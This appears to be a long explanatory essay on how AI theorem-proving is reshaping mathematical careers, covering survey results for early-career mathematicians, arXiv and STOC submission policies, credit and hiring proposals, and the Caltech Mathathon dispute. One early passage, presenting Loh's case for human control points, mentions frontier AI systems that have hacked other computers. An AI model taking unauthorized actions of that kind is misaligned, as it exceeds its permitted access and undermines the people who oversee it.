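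Automation can also affect people who keep their jobs. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026) models workers who value knowing that the output depends on them. They lose some of that satisfaction when a machine could credibly do the work instead. Employers have to pay more to keep them if wages adjust fully, but workers bear some of the loss if wages adjust only partly, which seems more likely at universities with fixed pay scales. In the model, a developer can profit from demonstrating its machine in public before selling access, because the demonstration makes human work less attractive. The result is theoretical, but mathematicians were in a very similar position when they read OpenAI's October results before they could use the model.

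### Too few people for the work

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and a former head coach of the US Olympiad team, expects a shortage of experts in every field. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish, then observes that no intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one. He concludes that if AI becomes far more capable than people, people need to keep control because they can't count on regaining it once they give it up.

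Older software followed instructions that people wrote, but nobody fully understands how frontier AI systems work, and some have already hacked other computers. Loh therefore wants a human expert in charge at every point where AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water. He thinks there will be far more of these points than experts to staff them, so AI companies will either slow down to match the supply or be forced to by disasters at unstaffed points. In mathematics, he wants research steered by people who are committed to humanity, which requires a community of mathematicians.

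The main gap in this argument is that a need for experts does not guarantee demand for them. A company that leaves a control point unstaffed saves a salary at once, while other people may suffer most of the losses from a disaster. So experts would be badly needed but still unemployed unless laws or insurers required companies to hire them. Much of the work would also go to engineers and security specialists. Loh seems aware that the case needs to be made. In Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society* (27 November 2026), he argued that every field, including mathematics, has to explain how it creates value for others.

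Sahai imagines an AI system that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant on principles nobody has thought of. AI might prove the design safe, but the theorem would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant. Someone would still have to understand the model, the evidence for it and how it might be wrong. Sahai proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically sophisticated people whom society could call on for such decisions. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, makes a similar case for having mathematically trained people throughout industry and government to question machines' conclusions.

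Sahai considers the objection that AI will make each person so effective that fewer can do the work. He replies that, however good the tools are, deep understanding takes time and people must work at a pace they can sustain. In effect, he is claiming that understanding limits how much each person can do, and that AI can't speed it up much.

Sahai imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of AI ideas. The number of jobs would then depend on how many results people decide to understand. If a separate group of five spent a year on each of OpenAI's 372 October results, the work would occupy 1,860 people. That is almost a quarter of the US academic research community in mathematics, which Braverman puts at roughly 8,000. If only one result in ten deserved such attention, 186 people would be enough. Sahai's forecast depends on AI continuing to produce important ideas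 and on somebody funding the groups, and so far only the first looks likely.

### Chess and Go

Professional chess survived superhuman programs because spectators want to watch people play, and Barak describes it as "actually thriving". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Lee retired three years later and gave AI's superiority as a reason, but professional Go tournaments continued.

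Chess programs have made strong moves almost free, but not contests between two people, which are a different product. The programs may even have helped these contests, because spectators can now use one to see who is winning a grandmaster game.

Some mathematical work, such as student competitions and public lectures, has the same protection, but most research doesn't. An engineer or an AI company that pays for a theorem wants the theorem, so cheap machine proofs compete directly with human research. Chess professionals also depend on a large audience of amateurs and on sponsors who want to reach them, while a typical research paper has a handful of readers. Even with that audience, only a small number of players make a good living from tournaments, so the survival of professional chess is weak evidence that a profession of thousands could support itself the same way.

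Chess coaching is a closer comparison. Many strong players earn most of their income from lessons, although their pupils can get better moves from a free program. Like mathematics teachers, they offer explanation, encouragement and a reason to practise, and two decades of superhuman chess programs haven't ended the demand for lessons. But those programs were poor at explaining their moves in words. Language models are much better at it, so coaches and teachers may now face stronger competition.

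## What is happening to early-career mathematicians?

Graduate students and postdocs have the most to lose if demand for mathematicians falls, because they don't yet have permanent jobs. In autumn 2026, Brandenberger and colleagues asked them whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the previous couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said it had gone down.

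Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first surveyed their own department. They then wrote a broader survey because people with secure jobs, such as Fields medallists, had dominated the debate about AI. It was open from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues at other universities passed it on to their departments, often through mailing lists, and it spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. The survey received responses from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most were in pure mathematics, and most worked in the United States.

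### Jobs, motivation and money

The answers to the other questions were similarly gloomy. The percentages below come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

| Question | Answers | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 266 | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | 21% |
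| Getting a tenure-track job | 262 | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | 17% |
| Motivation for research | 263 | 77% less | 10% more | 13% |
| Using AI for research | 230 | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it | 14% |

Romero thinks these results show a dying field, but concedes that moods change by the week and that people may not do what they now expect to do. The figures also give the direction of the changes but not their size. Suppose 100 young mathematicians each had a 60% chance of staying, and the chance fell for 70 of them. If it fell to 50%, about 53 of the 100 would stay instead of 60. If it fell to 20%, 32 would stay. The survey results are compatible with either case. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so, and 56% were undecided.

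AI would not necessarily make tenure-track jobs harder to get. If the number of posts stays the same, a job that one candidate loses goes to another, and everyone who leaves the field improves the odds for those who remain. One respondent expected jobs to become harder to get only if their number dropped drastically. Others feared such a drop. One compared the cost of a $40,000-a-year postdoc with $2,000 of computing for a professor, and had "no faith" in administrators to make the right choice.

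Many people who disliked AI still used it. Of the 227 who listed their uses, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors, 54% to prove specific results, and only 13% to generate complete proofs.

Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% (about 112 people, or 42% of the whole sample) paid themselves. Universities or departments paid for 23%, advisers or research groups paid for 20%, and AI companies gave 12% free access; some people chose more than one answer. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, adds that about 17% of respondents spent $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro. Some of them may not have paid for it themselves, since the form asked about models and payment separately.

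### What 268 volunteers can show

Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an "informal temperature check". If they had picked 266 people at random, the 69.9% would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. But people chose whether to answer, which could matter much more. Let π be the true share of early-career mathematicians whose chance of staying has fallen, and suppose those people were r times as likely as the others to fill in the form. The share in the sample would then be

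$$s = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

With 70% of respondents worried, the true share is 54% if worried people were twice as likely as others to answer, and 44% if they were three times as likely. It is 82% if they were only half as likely, perhaps because they were tired of the subject. Nobody knows the actual ratio, or even how many people saw the invitation.

About 186 survey respondents thought they had become less likely to stay. The free responses also describe specific ways AI had changed respondents' work.

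AI may not be the only cause. The question about staying in mathematics didn't mention AI, though it came straight after one that did. *Before the Exodus*, a survey of 916 young US biomedical scientists, found that barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The survey took place in early 2025, just after major changes to US science funding and before AI could prove much of interest. American mathematicians also depend on federal grants, which were scarce in 2026. Still, the question about staying in mathematics covered only the last couple of months, when AI had changed far more than the budget.

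Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved six weeks later. Opinions had probably already shifted over the summer. At the mathematicians' congress in Philadelphia, a reporter interviewed over 20 people, including incoming graduate students, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. Their optimism may reflect the timing, since the interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes proof, but people may also sound more cheerful to a reporter than on an anonymous form.

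In a newer survey, *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) of the University of Bristol invited free-form answers from mathematicians at any career stage, and publishes them in full. Hagen also asks where respondents stand in the profession and the economy, to see how this affects their views. The questionnaire isn't meant to produce statistics, and Hagen understood that other people were planning a more rigorous survey with social scientists.

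In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to an anonymous poll in which people rate statements about AI, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and add their own. Participants must have published an article in a mathematics journal in the last five years. This rule excludes outsiders, but it also excludes new PhDs whose first paper is still with a journal, who are among the people with the most at stake.

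### Afraid to talk about work

Tao's worry that researchers would start to hide promising questions had already come true for some respondents. One research group, which had agreed to use little AI on its problems and none for generating ideas, showed a visiting graduate student some unfinished work. After the visit, the student privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. The respondent wasn't surprised that AI could solve it, but found it unnerving that a guest would try this without warning anyone.

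Another respondent had lost a moderate result to a group that used AI. A third had seen collaborators' papers "killed" by AI announcements on the same topics, and was now afraid to share ongoing work, something they used to enjoy. Others had become reluctant to post preprints on social media, or thought it was no longer safe to end a paper with open problems and future directions.

One respondent wrote that nobody could publish partial results any more, even on an original problem, because somebody else might quickly solve all of it. Partial results used to let people show progress on problems that took years.

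The risk of being scooped builds up over time, so it affects long projects most. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each month that someone with an AI system would solve the problem you are working on, a three-month project would have an 86% chance of not being scooped ($0.95^3$), but a two-year project would have only a 29% chance ($0.95^{24}$). Respondents were making this kind of calculation. One had avoided at least two projects on well-known conjectures, for fear of spending two months on a problem that AI would then solve from a single prompt. Another was working only on questions that didn't appear in the literature, and still worried that someone would try them on a model.

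Radar Digital reports that 76.5% of respondents would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. According to Romero, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and six "very happy".

### Using AI to keep up

One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics, but felt forced to consider it because competitors were using it to work faster. Game theorists would recognize this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally good students want the same job, which is worth 10 points to each of them, and using AI costs 2 points in lost learning and enjoyment. If both or neither use AI, each has a 50% chance of getting the job. If only one does, that student's chance rises to 80%. Your expected score is then:

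| | Rival avoids AI | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| You avoid AI | 5 | 2 |
| You use AI | 6 | 3 |

You gain a point by using AI whether or not your rival does. But if you both use it, you each end up with 3 points instead of 5. This assumes that AI only helps you compete for the job. If it also helps you do mathematics that you value, the 2-point loss shrinks or disappears, and there is no dilemma.

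The same respondent would "strictly abide" by a rule for the whole field, and use even less AI than it allowed. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since there is no reliable way to detect AI use in mathematics. A doctoral student who avoided AI altogether complained that classmates who used it had more publications, and doubted that they were honest about their AI use in their papers. Another non-user expected to get no credit for abstaining, because people now assume everyone uses AI.

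One student was under pressure from an adviser who expected heavy use of AI, which left less time to learn things the slow way. Another respondent worried that, unless hiring criteria changed, the job market would become a "class struggle" between people who could afford the most powerful models and people who couldn't.

### Losing the struggle

Several respondents thought they were learning less. One said they built intuition by studying earlier attempts at a problem, finding out why those had failed, and running into dead ends themselves. They compared getting a proof from AI to crossing a sound bridge between two mountain peaks without having touched the rock in the valley, because they could tell that the proof was correct but not why it had to work.

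A second respondent sometimes had AI explain an argument step by step instead of working it out, and felt this was "making me stupider". Each time they skipped the effort, it was harder to make it the next time. A third had given up on technical proofs because AI found them so easily, and had turned to more conceptual work, but wasn't sure whether the change was good or bad. Losing practice at technical proofs may be worth it to get better at conceptual work, if the conceptual work doesn't depend on the technical skill.

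These accounts are the survey's only evidence of skill loss, and people can misjudge their own abilities, as the software developers in METR's study misjudged their speed. Someone who notices how much faster AI is may feel less capable without having lost any skill. Checking whether students' oral exam results have changed since 2025 would help, because students have no access to AI in those exams.

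Students may also be getting less human teaching. One respondent had often noticed professors referring students to AI when the students had asked for a person's guidance. Another said several professors had given them AI-generated proofs to check, and found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker".

### The people who are pleased

About a tenth of respondents felt more motivated, and nearly a third of those who rated the experience liked using AI. One respondent found it at least as helpful as their adviser, and another felt less daunted by unsolved problems. A third respondent spent less time on the details of arguments and more on organizing and streamlining ideas.

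Some had never cared much about being first. "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine," one wrote. Another thought that people who wanted to quit because AI could do the research better were treating the beauty of mathematics as conditional. One was relieved that new results would count for less, and expected this to end the "toxic publish-or-perish culture" and improve teaching and exposition.

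Many respondents who gave favourable accounts also had reservations. One had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed the fun of struggling with the questions. Another was getting more done than before but was much more pessimistic about the future, because AI seemed likely to catch up on the remaining tasks within a year.

### A career in digestion

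Brandenberger and colleagues also asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became the main creative task. DeepTech reports that more than half would not. This is a problem if, as many senior mathematicians expect, explaining and absorbing AI's proofs becomes a large part of the job.

According to DeepTech, when respondents picked up to five favourite things about mathematics, the most popular were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, followed by solving problems. People who care most about understanding might enjoy digesting proofs, but the ranking doesn't mean they would happily give up problem-solving, because they could choose several things. The respondent who wrote about the bridge gained understanding by finding the proof.

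Others doubted that the jobs would exist. One respondent thought that tenured professors were leading the conversation about digestion because they were wondering what to do once AI outclassed them at proving theorems. The respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding digestion on a large scale.

In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme that includes workshops and checking AI-assisted results but would create no permanent jobs. If all the money went on postdocs at $100,000 a year, it would pay for 75 two-year posts. DeepTech quotes a similar estimate from a commenter on Tao's blog, who objected that most of the money would go to checking AI's output and learning to use the tools.

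### Problems for beginners

Senior mathematicians used to have plenty of small problems to give beginners. One respondent's first paper began when an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations to extend an earlier result to a more general case. The respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. AI could now easily do those calculations and save the older student time, but the two students might then never work together.

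Small, well-defined problems that standard methods can solve are good for beginners for much the same reasons that they are easy for AI. Another respondent feared that entry-level problems would run out within a couple of years.

AI has also made it less impressive to solve a hard problem. In July, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. ChatGPT had just solved two other major problems. Howlett (2026) writes in *The summer AI ate math* that any one of these results would have been enough to get a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

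Beginners can still practise on problems that AI has solved or could solve, just as students have always learned from textbook exercises whose answers are already known. But an exercise can't give them a publication, or the experience of being useful to someone who needs the answer. If departments want to keep small research problems as training, they have to find another way to reward the student, and the supervisor has to accept that the work will take weeks longer than it would with AI.

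The respondent who got a start from those calculations proposed giving good projects to PhD students even if ChatGPT can do them.

### Ranade's public-goods problem

The day after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, a student came to Gireeja Ranade's office hours at Berkeley, asked to talk about it, and said, "I really need some therapy." In late October, another student told her they no longer felt like putting in any effort, now that models could do everything from a prompt. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) asks what will happen to ordinary mathematicians and why students would train to become one, but she isn't worried about whether mathematics will survive.

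Mathematics used to be a safe career choice. Ranade, now a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, trained for the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager. She didn't make the team, but her parents were happy for her to spend years on hard problems because people who were good at mathematics got solid jobs. Undergraduates who did research in her lab used to apply for PhDs, but many now prefer to go straight into industry.

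Ranade argues that even if a few outstanding or devoted mathematicians would be enough, as some people say, society would have to train tens of thousands of students to discover the outstanding ones, just as basketball needs neighbourhood and college teams to produce a Stephen Curry. If one student in 10,000 has exceptional talent and nobody can tell in advance which one, training 50,000 students would find five such people on average, while training 2,000 would have only an 18% chance of finding any. The loss of talent would be smaller if the most talented students were the most likely to stay in mathematics. They might be, since they have the best chance of a job, but they also have the best offers from elsewhere.

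Ranade expects developers to create benchmarks for asking good questions and giving clear explanations, and she expects models to become good at both. Even so, she argues that society needs to maintain its intellectual culture, which takes large numbers of students with degrees in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, so it must find ways to make students want the training.

She calls this a public goods problem. People benefit from a public good, such as street lighting, whether or not they pay for it, so they tend to pay for too little of it. Suppose advanced training costs a student $100,000 in lost earnings, later raises their income by $150,000, and is worth $80,000 to other people. The student will choose to train. If AI cuts the gain in income to $60,000, the student won't, even though the total benefit of $140,000 still exceeds the cost. A grant of a little over $40,000 would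 change the student's mind and leave everyone else better off too.

If the training is worth only $30,000 to others, the total benefit is $90,000 and the student is right to do something else. The case for paying students therefore depends on how much others gain from their training, which is hard to measure. Ranade's examples of such gains are cultural. As a child, she saw the Nobel prizes in the newspaper every year and learned that people valued intellectual achievement, long before she could understand the work. She worries about what will guide the next generation if mathematicians keep their jobs but are no longer seen as heroes.

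### Learning with and without AI

According to DeepTech, more than half of the survey's respondents gave their departments a failing mark for their response to AI. "They don't know what to do," one wrote. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, which Proofs and Prompts ran in 2026, urged tenured colleagues to read an anonymous doctoral student's post on the subject because many students shared its views. DeepTech also reports that in November the German Mathematical Society called on the whole community to create better conditions for young researchers, who are under the most pressure from evaluation.

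Some students have set their own rules for using AI. One doctoral student avoids it completely, believing that letting it do the thinking at this stage would damage their ability to solve problems later. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, calls mathematicians who abstain "AI vegans". One respondent would limit AI to refereeing and educational uses, such as reviewing the literature or understanding an argument in a paper. That limit would still allow step-by-step explanations, which another respondent blamed for getting worse at reading proofs. Whether students try a problem before turning to AI may therefore matter more than what they use it for.

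Courses can set different rules for different purposes. An August report from MIT (2026) on AI in teaching and research training, which covers all subjects, gives instructors four sample policies: allow unrestricted use of AI, allow it only as a support tool, require it, or prohibit it. A mathematics department could, for example, prohibit AI in a first course on writing proofs and require it in a later course on checking them. Setting separate rules for different parts of research is harder, because a doctoral student's project lasts for years and competes with the work of people under no such rules.

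In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue against blanket bans, which they think would hide AI use or push it into other research communities. They want collective rules instead, which would protect the groups most affected and be drawn up with their input. One of their principles is that unpublished research should be protected by default. Under such a rule, the visiting graduate student would presumably have had to ask before giving the group's problem to a model.

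## How are publication, credit and hiring changing?

Some collective rules already exist, mostly because moderators and conference committees could no longer keep up with the number of papers. arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their preprints, received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, but it still received 42,152 submissions that month, a record according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

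### arXiv's monthly limit

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years from September 2016 to September 2024, then almost doubled again by September 2026. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the papers submitted that month generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only those who far exceeded it. Boboris calls arXiv's new rule a "stopgap" that gives the site time to improve its moderation.

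theHigherGeometer pointed out that the limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. Five co-authors who take turns submitting can therefore post ten papers a month, while someone who works alone can post two. telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. The rule is also harder on newcomers if moderators reject their papers more often, because each rejection uses half a month's allowance.

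October's record number of papers is weak evidence that the limit of two papers a month failed. October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 papers to 1,360. Without the limit, it might have risen faster. But the limit still allows 24 papers a year, far more than most mathematicians write, so it doesn't stop thousands of people from each submitting one extra paper.

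Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, even though people working with AI can get from a question to a result in days. Researchers can still publish elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it put its 722 October papers on GitHub. A single submitter would have needed 30 years to post them all on arXiv. Publishing elsewhere suits a famous company better than an unknown mathematician, because few people would find the mathematician's paper on a personal website.

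arXiv had already tried penalties. According to Economist Writing Every Day, the moderator Thomas Dietterich announced on 14 May that all the authors of a paper would face serious consequences, including a ban, if it contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked AI-generated text. Examples include invented references and a leftover offer from the model to make changes. An author can easily have a second model remove such traces, and a false lemma leaves none. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) also doubted that arXiv's staff could apply the policy on a large scale.

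### STOC's new rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Its 99-member committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives three reasons for them. The committee could not properly discuss a very large number of papers. It also expected more mediocre papers from people who don't know the field's standards and so wouldn't hold weak work back. Finally, people come to STOC to meet and learn, and speakers are little use for that if they can't answer basic questions about a paper that AI generated for them.

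To limit the volume, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. The cap applies to every listed author, so co-authors can't take turns submitting as they can on arXiv, but they can leave names off their papers. A professor who works with eight students may have to leave their name off some of the students' papers. Those students could lose a well-known co-author but get clearer credit. The cap didn't keep submissions at their old level, since it wouldn't stop many new authors from submitting one paper each.

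STOC sets the same submission limit for beginners and professors. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. The one-paper limit stops newcomers from submitting large numbers of generated papers, but it also prevents a talented student with two good papers from submitting both.

STOC submissions are no longer anonymous. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and knowing their names makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. At SODA, where submissions were anonymous, the team that had never read its own submission told Kretschmer and his colleagues that it was testing whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees, and that it would use their comments to train its system. Naming authors might discourage this, because few researchers would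 want to do it under their own names. But it puts unknown authors at a disadvantage, because reviewers may give a famous name or university the benefit of the doubt.

STOC also makes every submission public. This lets reviewers put papers into an LLM without breaching confidentiality, and the committee hopes it will discourage authors from submitting unfinished drafts. But after STOC announces its decisions on 1 February 2027, anyone can compare the submissions with the accepted papers and see whose work it rejected. Public rejection is harder on a student who is applying for jobs than on a professor.

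STOC's original call for papers required authors to post their submissions on arXiv before the 2 November deadline. Under arXiv's new limit, someone who finished five single-author papers in October could have posted only four in time, two in October and two at the start of November. STOC's organizers now post the papers themselves, which avoids the problem.

### What a video can test

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the paper on camera. Authors may use AI to prepare slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

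Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. Most reviewers will probably watch a video only if they want help with the proof or suspect that the authors don't understand it.

The video rule makes it harder to submit a paper that nobody has read. But an author could memorize an AI-written script, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording with a question. Ten minutes of live questions per paper would be a better test and would take about 280 hours in total, though an author and a suitable expert would have to be free at the same time. A video also favours confident speakers with good English. Reviewers are supposed to ignore production quality, but they may find it harder to tell nervousness from a lack of understanding.

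STOC treats its new rules as experiments. FOCS, the field's other main general conference, has not yet chosen its own. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are using the *FOCS community survey* to collect opinions until 4 January 2027 on how to change FOCS's reviewing and format, but the results will not be binding.

### Kretschmer's case for detailed disclosure

STOC lets authors and reviewers use LLMs but expects them to disclose how. It suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if the authors used no AI. Authors don't have to mention minor corrections to their own prose, which protects those who use a model only to improve their English.

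In October, Kretschmer urged all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure. He argues that mathematicians have never had to make research ethics a central concern. They don't experiment on people, and their proofs spared them the crisis that psychology and medicine had over results nobody could reproduce.

However, readers can rely on a proof only if somebody has checked it. SODA's reviewers did not have to read past the first ten pages of a submission, which helps explain how a paper whose later proofs were empty could get good scores. If the paper had stated that AI wrote those proofs, reviewers would have known to check them.

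In his own disclosure, Kretschmer names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what he used it for, including finding historical examples, searching for legal precedents and preparing the bibliography. With that detail, a sceptical reader would know to check the examples and references.

But honest authors may be worse off. SODA's disclosure rule had so many holes that Kretschmer considers it "effectively useless", and authors who broke it rarely faced any discipline. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of papers that don't mention AI but only 20% of equally good papers that do. If reviewers detect and reject a concealed case with probability d, an author who hides AI use has an acceptance chance of

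$$0.25\,(1-d),$$

which is better than 20% as long as d is below 20%. With little enforcement, honesty costs the author almost five percentage points.

If the conference also banned offenders from its next edition, where they would have had another 25% chance of acceptance, hiding AI use would no longer benefit them once the chance of detection, d, exceeded 10%. Even that detection rate may be hard to achieve, because text detectors work poorly on mathematics and a careful author leaves few other clues.

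Conferences could instead tell reviewers not to mark a paper down for disclosed AI use. That would work if reviewers only had to judge whether the theorem is correct, which they can often check with a complete Lean proof anyway. It would work less well if they also wanted to judge how much credit the authors deserve. Someone who discloses that AI had the main idea should presumably get less credit for it, so some authors would still lose credit by disclosing.

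### Sharing credit for an AI discovery

STOC accepts only humans as authors and holds them responsible for everything in the paper, including any mistakes. This policy doesn't settle who should share the credit when AI finds something that other people were looking for.

Personal courtesy can still settle some cases. The August Monash Lens article *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a search for an object inside the Monster group, the largest of the 26 exceptional finite simple groups. The mathematician who wrote it had spent more than two years on the search with collaborators before another colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, found the object in 43 hours with an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster. The model generalized an existing algorithm, which the collaborators thought would have taken them months.

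Rizzoli could have published first, but he invited the others to write a joint paper, so their two years of searching still led to a publication. They were lucky that a colleague made the discovery, because a stranger might not have known about their project or felt any obligation to them.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to weaken what they call the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority and build publication records. They would like the profession to value understanding, judgement and communication more. Young mathematicians can safely stop competing for priority only if the people who hire them stop rewarding it.

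### Three papers and a conversation

Fortnow reported in November, in *How Will We Judge?*, that a group of theoretical computer science faculty had proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. The committees would also test how well the candidate understands these works.

The limit removes the reward for submitting 20 generated papers instead of three careful ones. It also favours people who were productive before July 2026. A candidate with 12 earlier papers could present 15 works, while one who began research that summer could present only three. To be fair to newer researchers, committees would have to allow for this difference.

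Candidates could still benefit from producing papers in bulk, because they would choose which three to submit. If each AI-assisted result has a 5% chance of being outstanding, someone with three results has a 14% chance of at least one outstanding result, while someone with 30 has a 79% chance. Candidates could also combine several results into one long paper. The test of understanding is therefore the more important half of the proposal, though candidates would need to master only the three papers they submitted.

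Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. A committee could ask a candidate what happens if one assumption is removed, or why an obvious approach fails. AI can help candidates prepare for such questions, but that is little cause for concern if they learn the answers by preparing. Cheating would be easier in a remote interview than in a conversation at a blackboard.

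Oral examinations take far more time than reading a publication list. If 300 people apply for a post and three professors examine each for an hour, the examinations take 900 hours of professors' time. Examining only a shortlist of ten takes 30 hours. Departments would probably still use papers and letters to draw up the shortlist, so candidates would still need papers to reach the examination that tests their understanding.

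Relying on evidence from mentoring and collaboration favors students at large departments, who have more chances to impress committee members than equally good students at isolated universities. Oral examinations put some excellent mathematicians who think slowly at a disadvantage. Giving candidates the questions a day in advance would help slow thinkers, but it would also let candidates consult AI. A committee could instead have candidates work on the questions for an afternoon in a room with paper and no computer, then talk to them.

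### From opposition to unrestricted use

These rules all assume that mathematicians will keep using AI. Weinreich instead calls for opposition to AI mathematics and for jobs for people who avoid it. Such jobs would help students who refuse to use AI and fear they can't compete with classmates who do, and would preserve some skill at working without it. But departments couldn't easily check whether the people they hired were avoiding AI, because its use in mathematics is hard to detect.

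Mathematicians could still be productive without AI in the summer of 2026. The same Monash Lens writer solved a problem about highly symmetric networks with Saul Freedman, who had refused to use AI because of its environmental and social effects. Two colleagues later said they had tried LLMs on the problem without success. The work predates OpenAI's September and October results, so it is only weak evidence that people who avoid AI can keep up now.

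The Leiden Declaration, published in June, is more moderate. Thousands of mathematicians had signed it by August, compared with the 25 Fields medallists who signed the September declaration. Its signatories want AI to augment human creativity rather than replace it, and they call for transparency, accountability and proper attribution. The Leiden Declaration lists five values of mathematical research and argues that AI threatens all of them.

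It is hard to write a rule that separates augmenting human work from replacing it. Rizzoli's use of AI augmented a project that people had begun, but it also replaced months of work that his colleagues might have learned from. Hiring committees and journals still have to decide how to treat such cases.

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group that formed in September, tries to give more practical guidance. One member, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, told Tang and Zhao that AI should be "a tool to increase that human understanding, but not to replace it" (*Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, 2026). The dozen Harvard mathematicians, researchers and lecturers they interviewed disagreed about how the field should use AI.

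The group depends on voluntary cooperation, and OpenAI followed only part of its advice in October. Etingof and Gerovitch welcome the group's work but think mathematicians are unlikely to slow AI's progress much. "There is no button to opt out," they write, though they respect colleagues who choose not to use AI.

Avasthi is closer to those who want unrestricted use. In this view, AI-assisted research is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi begins the post by disclosing that Claude organized it from a list of complaints, and that Avasthi then argued with Claude and revised the draft. So someone can reject limits on output and still tell readers how they used AI. The case for unrestricted use is weaker when a volunteer must spend hours on each extra paper than when readers can check the result easily.

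### The Caltech Mathathon

In September, a student competition made these disagreements public. Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), many of them undergraduates, wanted to give about a hundred teams 40 hours to solve open problems with AI. Caltech Mathathon (2026) first advertised the event for 9 to 11 October, with more than $1 million in AI credits. By early September, the organizers had moved it to 30 October and had $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, or about $20,000 per team.

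On 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians published *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026). Four Caltech doctoral students signed first, and Peter Scholze and Henry Wilton were also signatories. The signatories asked the organizers to abandon the Mathathon. They argued that 40 hours was too short to understand, solve and communicate a research problem, that undergraduates might be unable to check what they produced, and that AI companies would take the credit for the students' effort.

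They also objected that other mathematicians would have to verify the results without pay. The organizers' plan supported this complaint, because they intended to award a second round of prizes after "the math community has had time to verify" the results. If each of a hundred teams produced one result that took a week to check, the checking would take one person about two years.

Other parts of the letter were less convincing. The signatories called it "empirically dubious" that AI could solve conjectures faster than people, a position that was already hard to defend that week. They also warned that taking part might damage students' reputations, but that depended partly on how established mathematicians, including the signatories, treated those students.

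The organizers had planned to check the teams' answers and also have the teams defend them before leading mathematicians, who would assess how well each team understood its own results. STOC and people who want to reform hiring now propose similar assessments. The two sides therefore agreed that understanding mattered, but disagreed about whether anyone could gain it in a weekend sponsored by AI companies.

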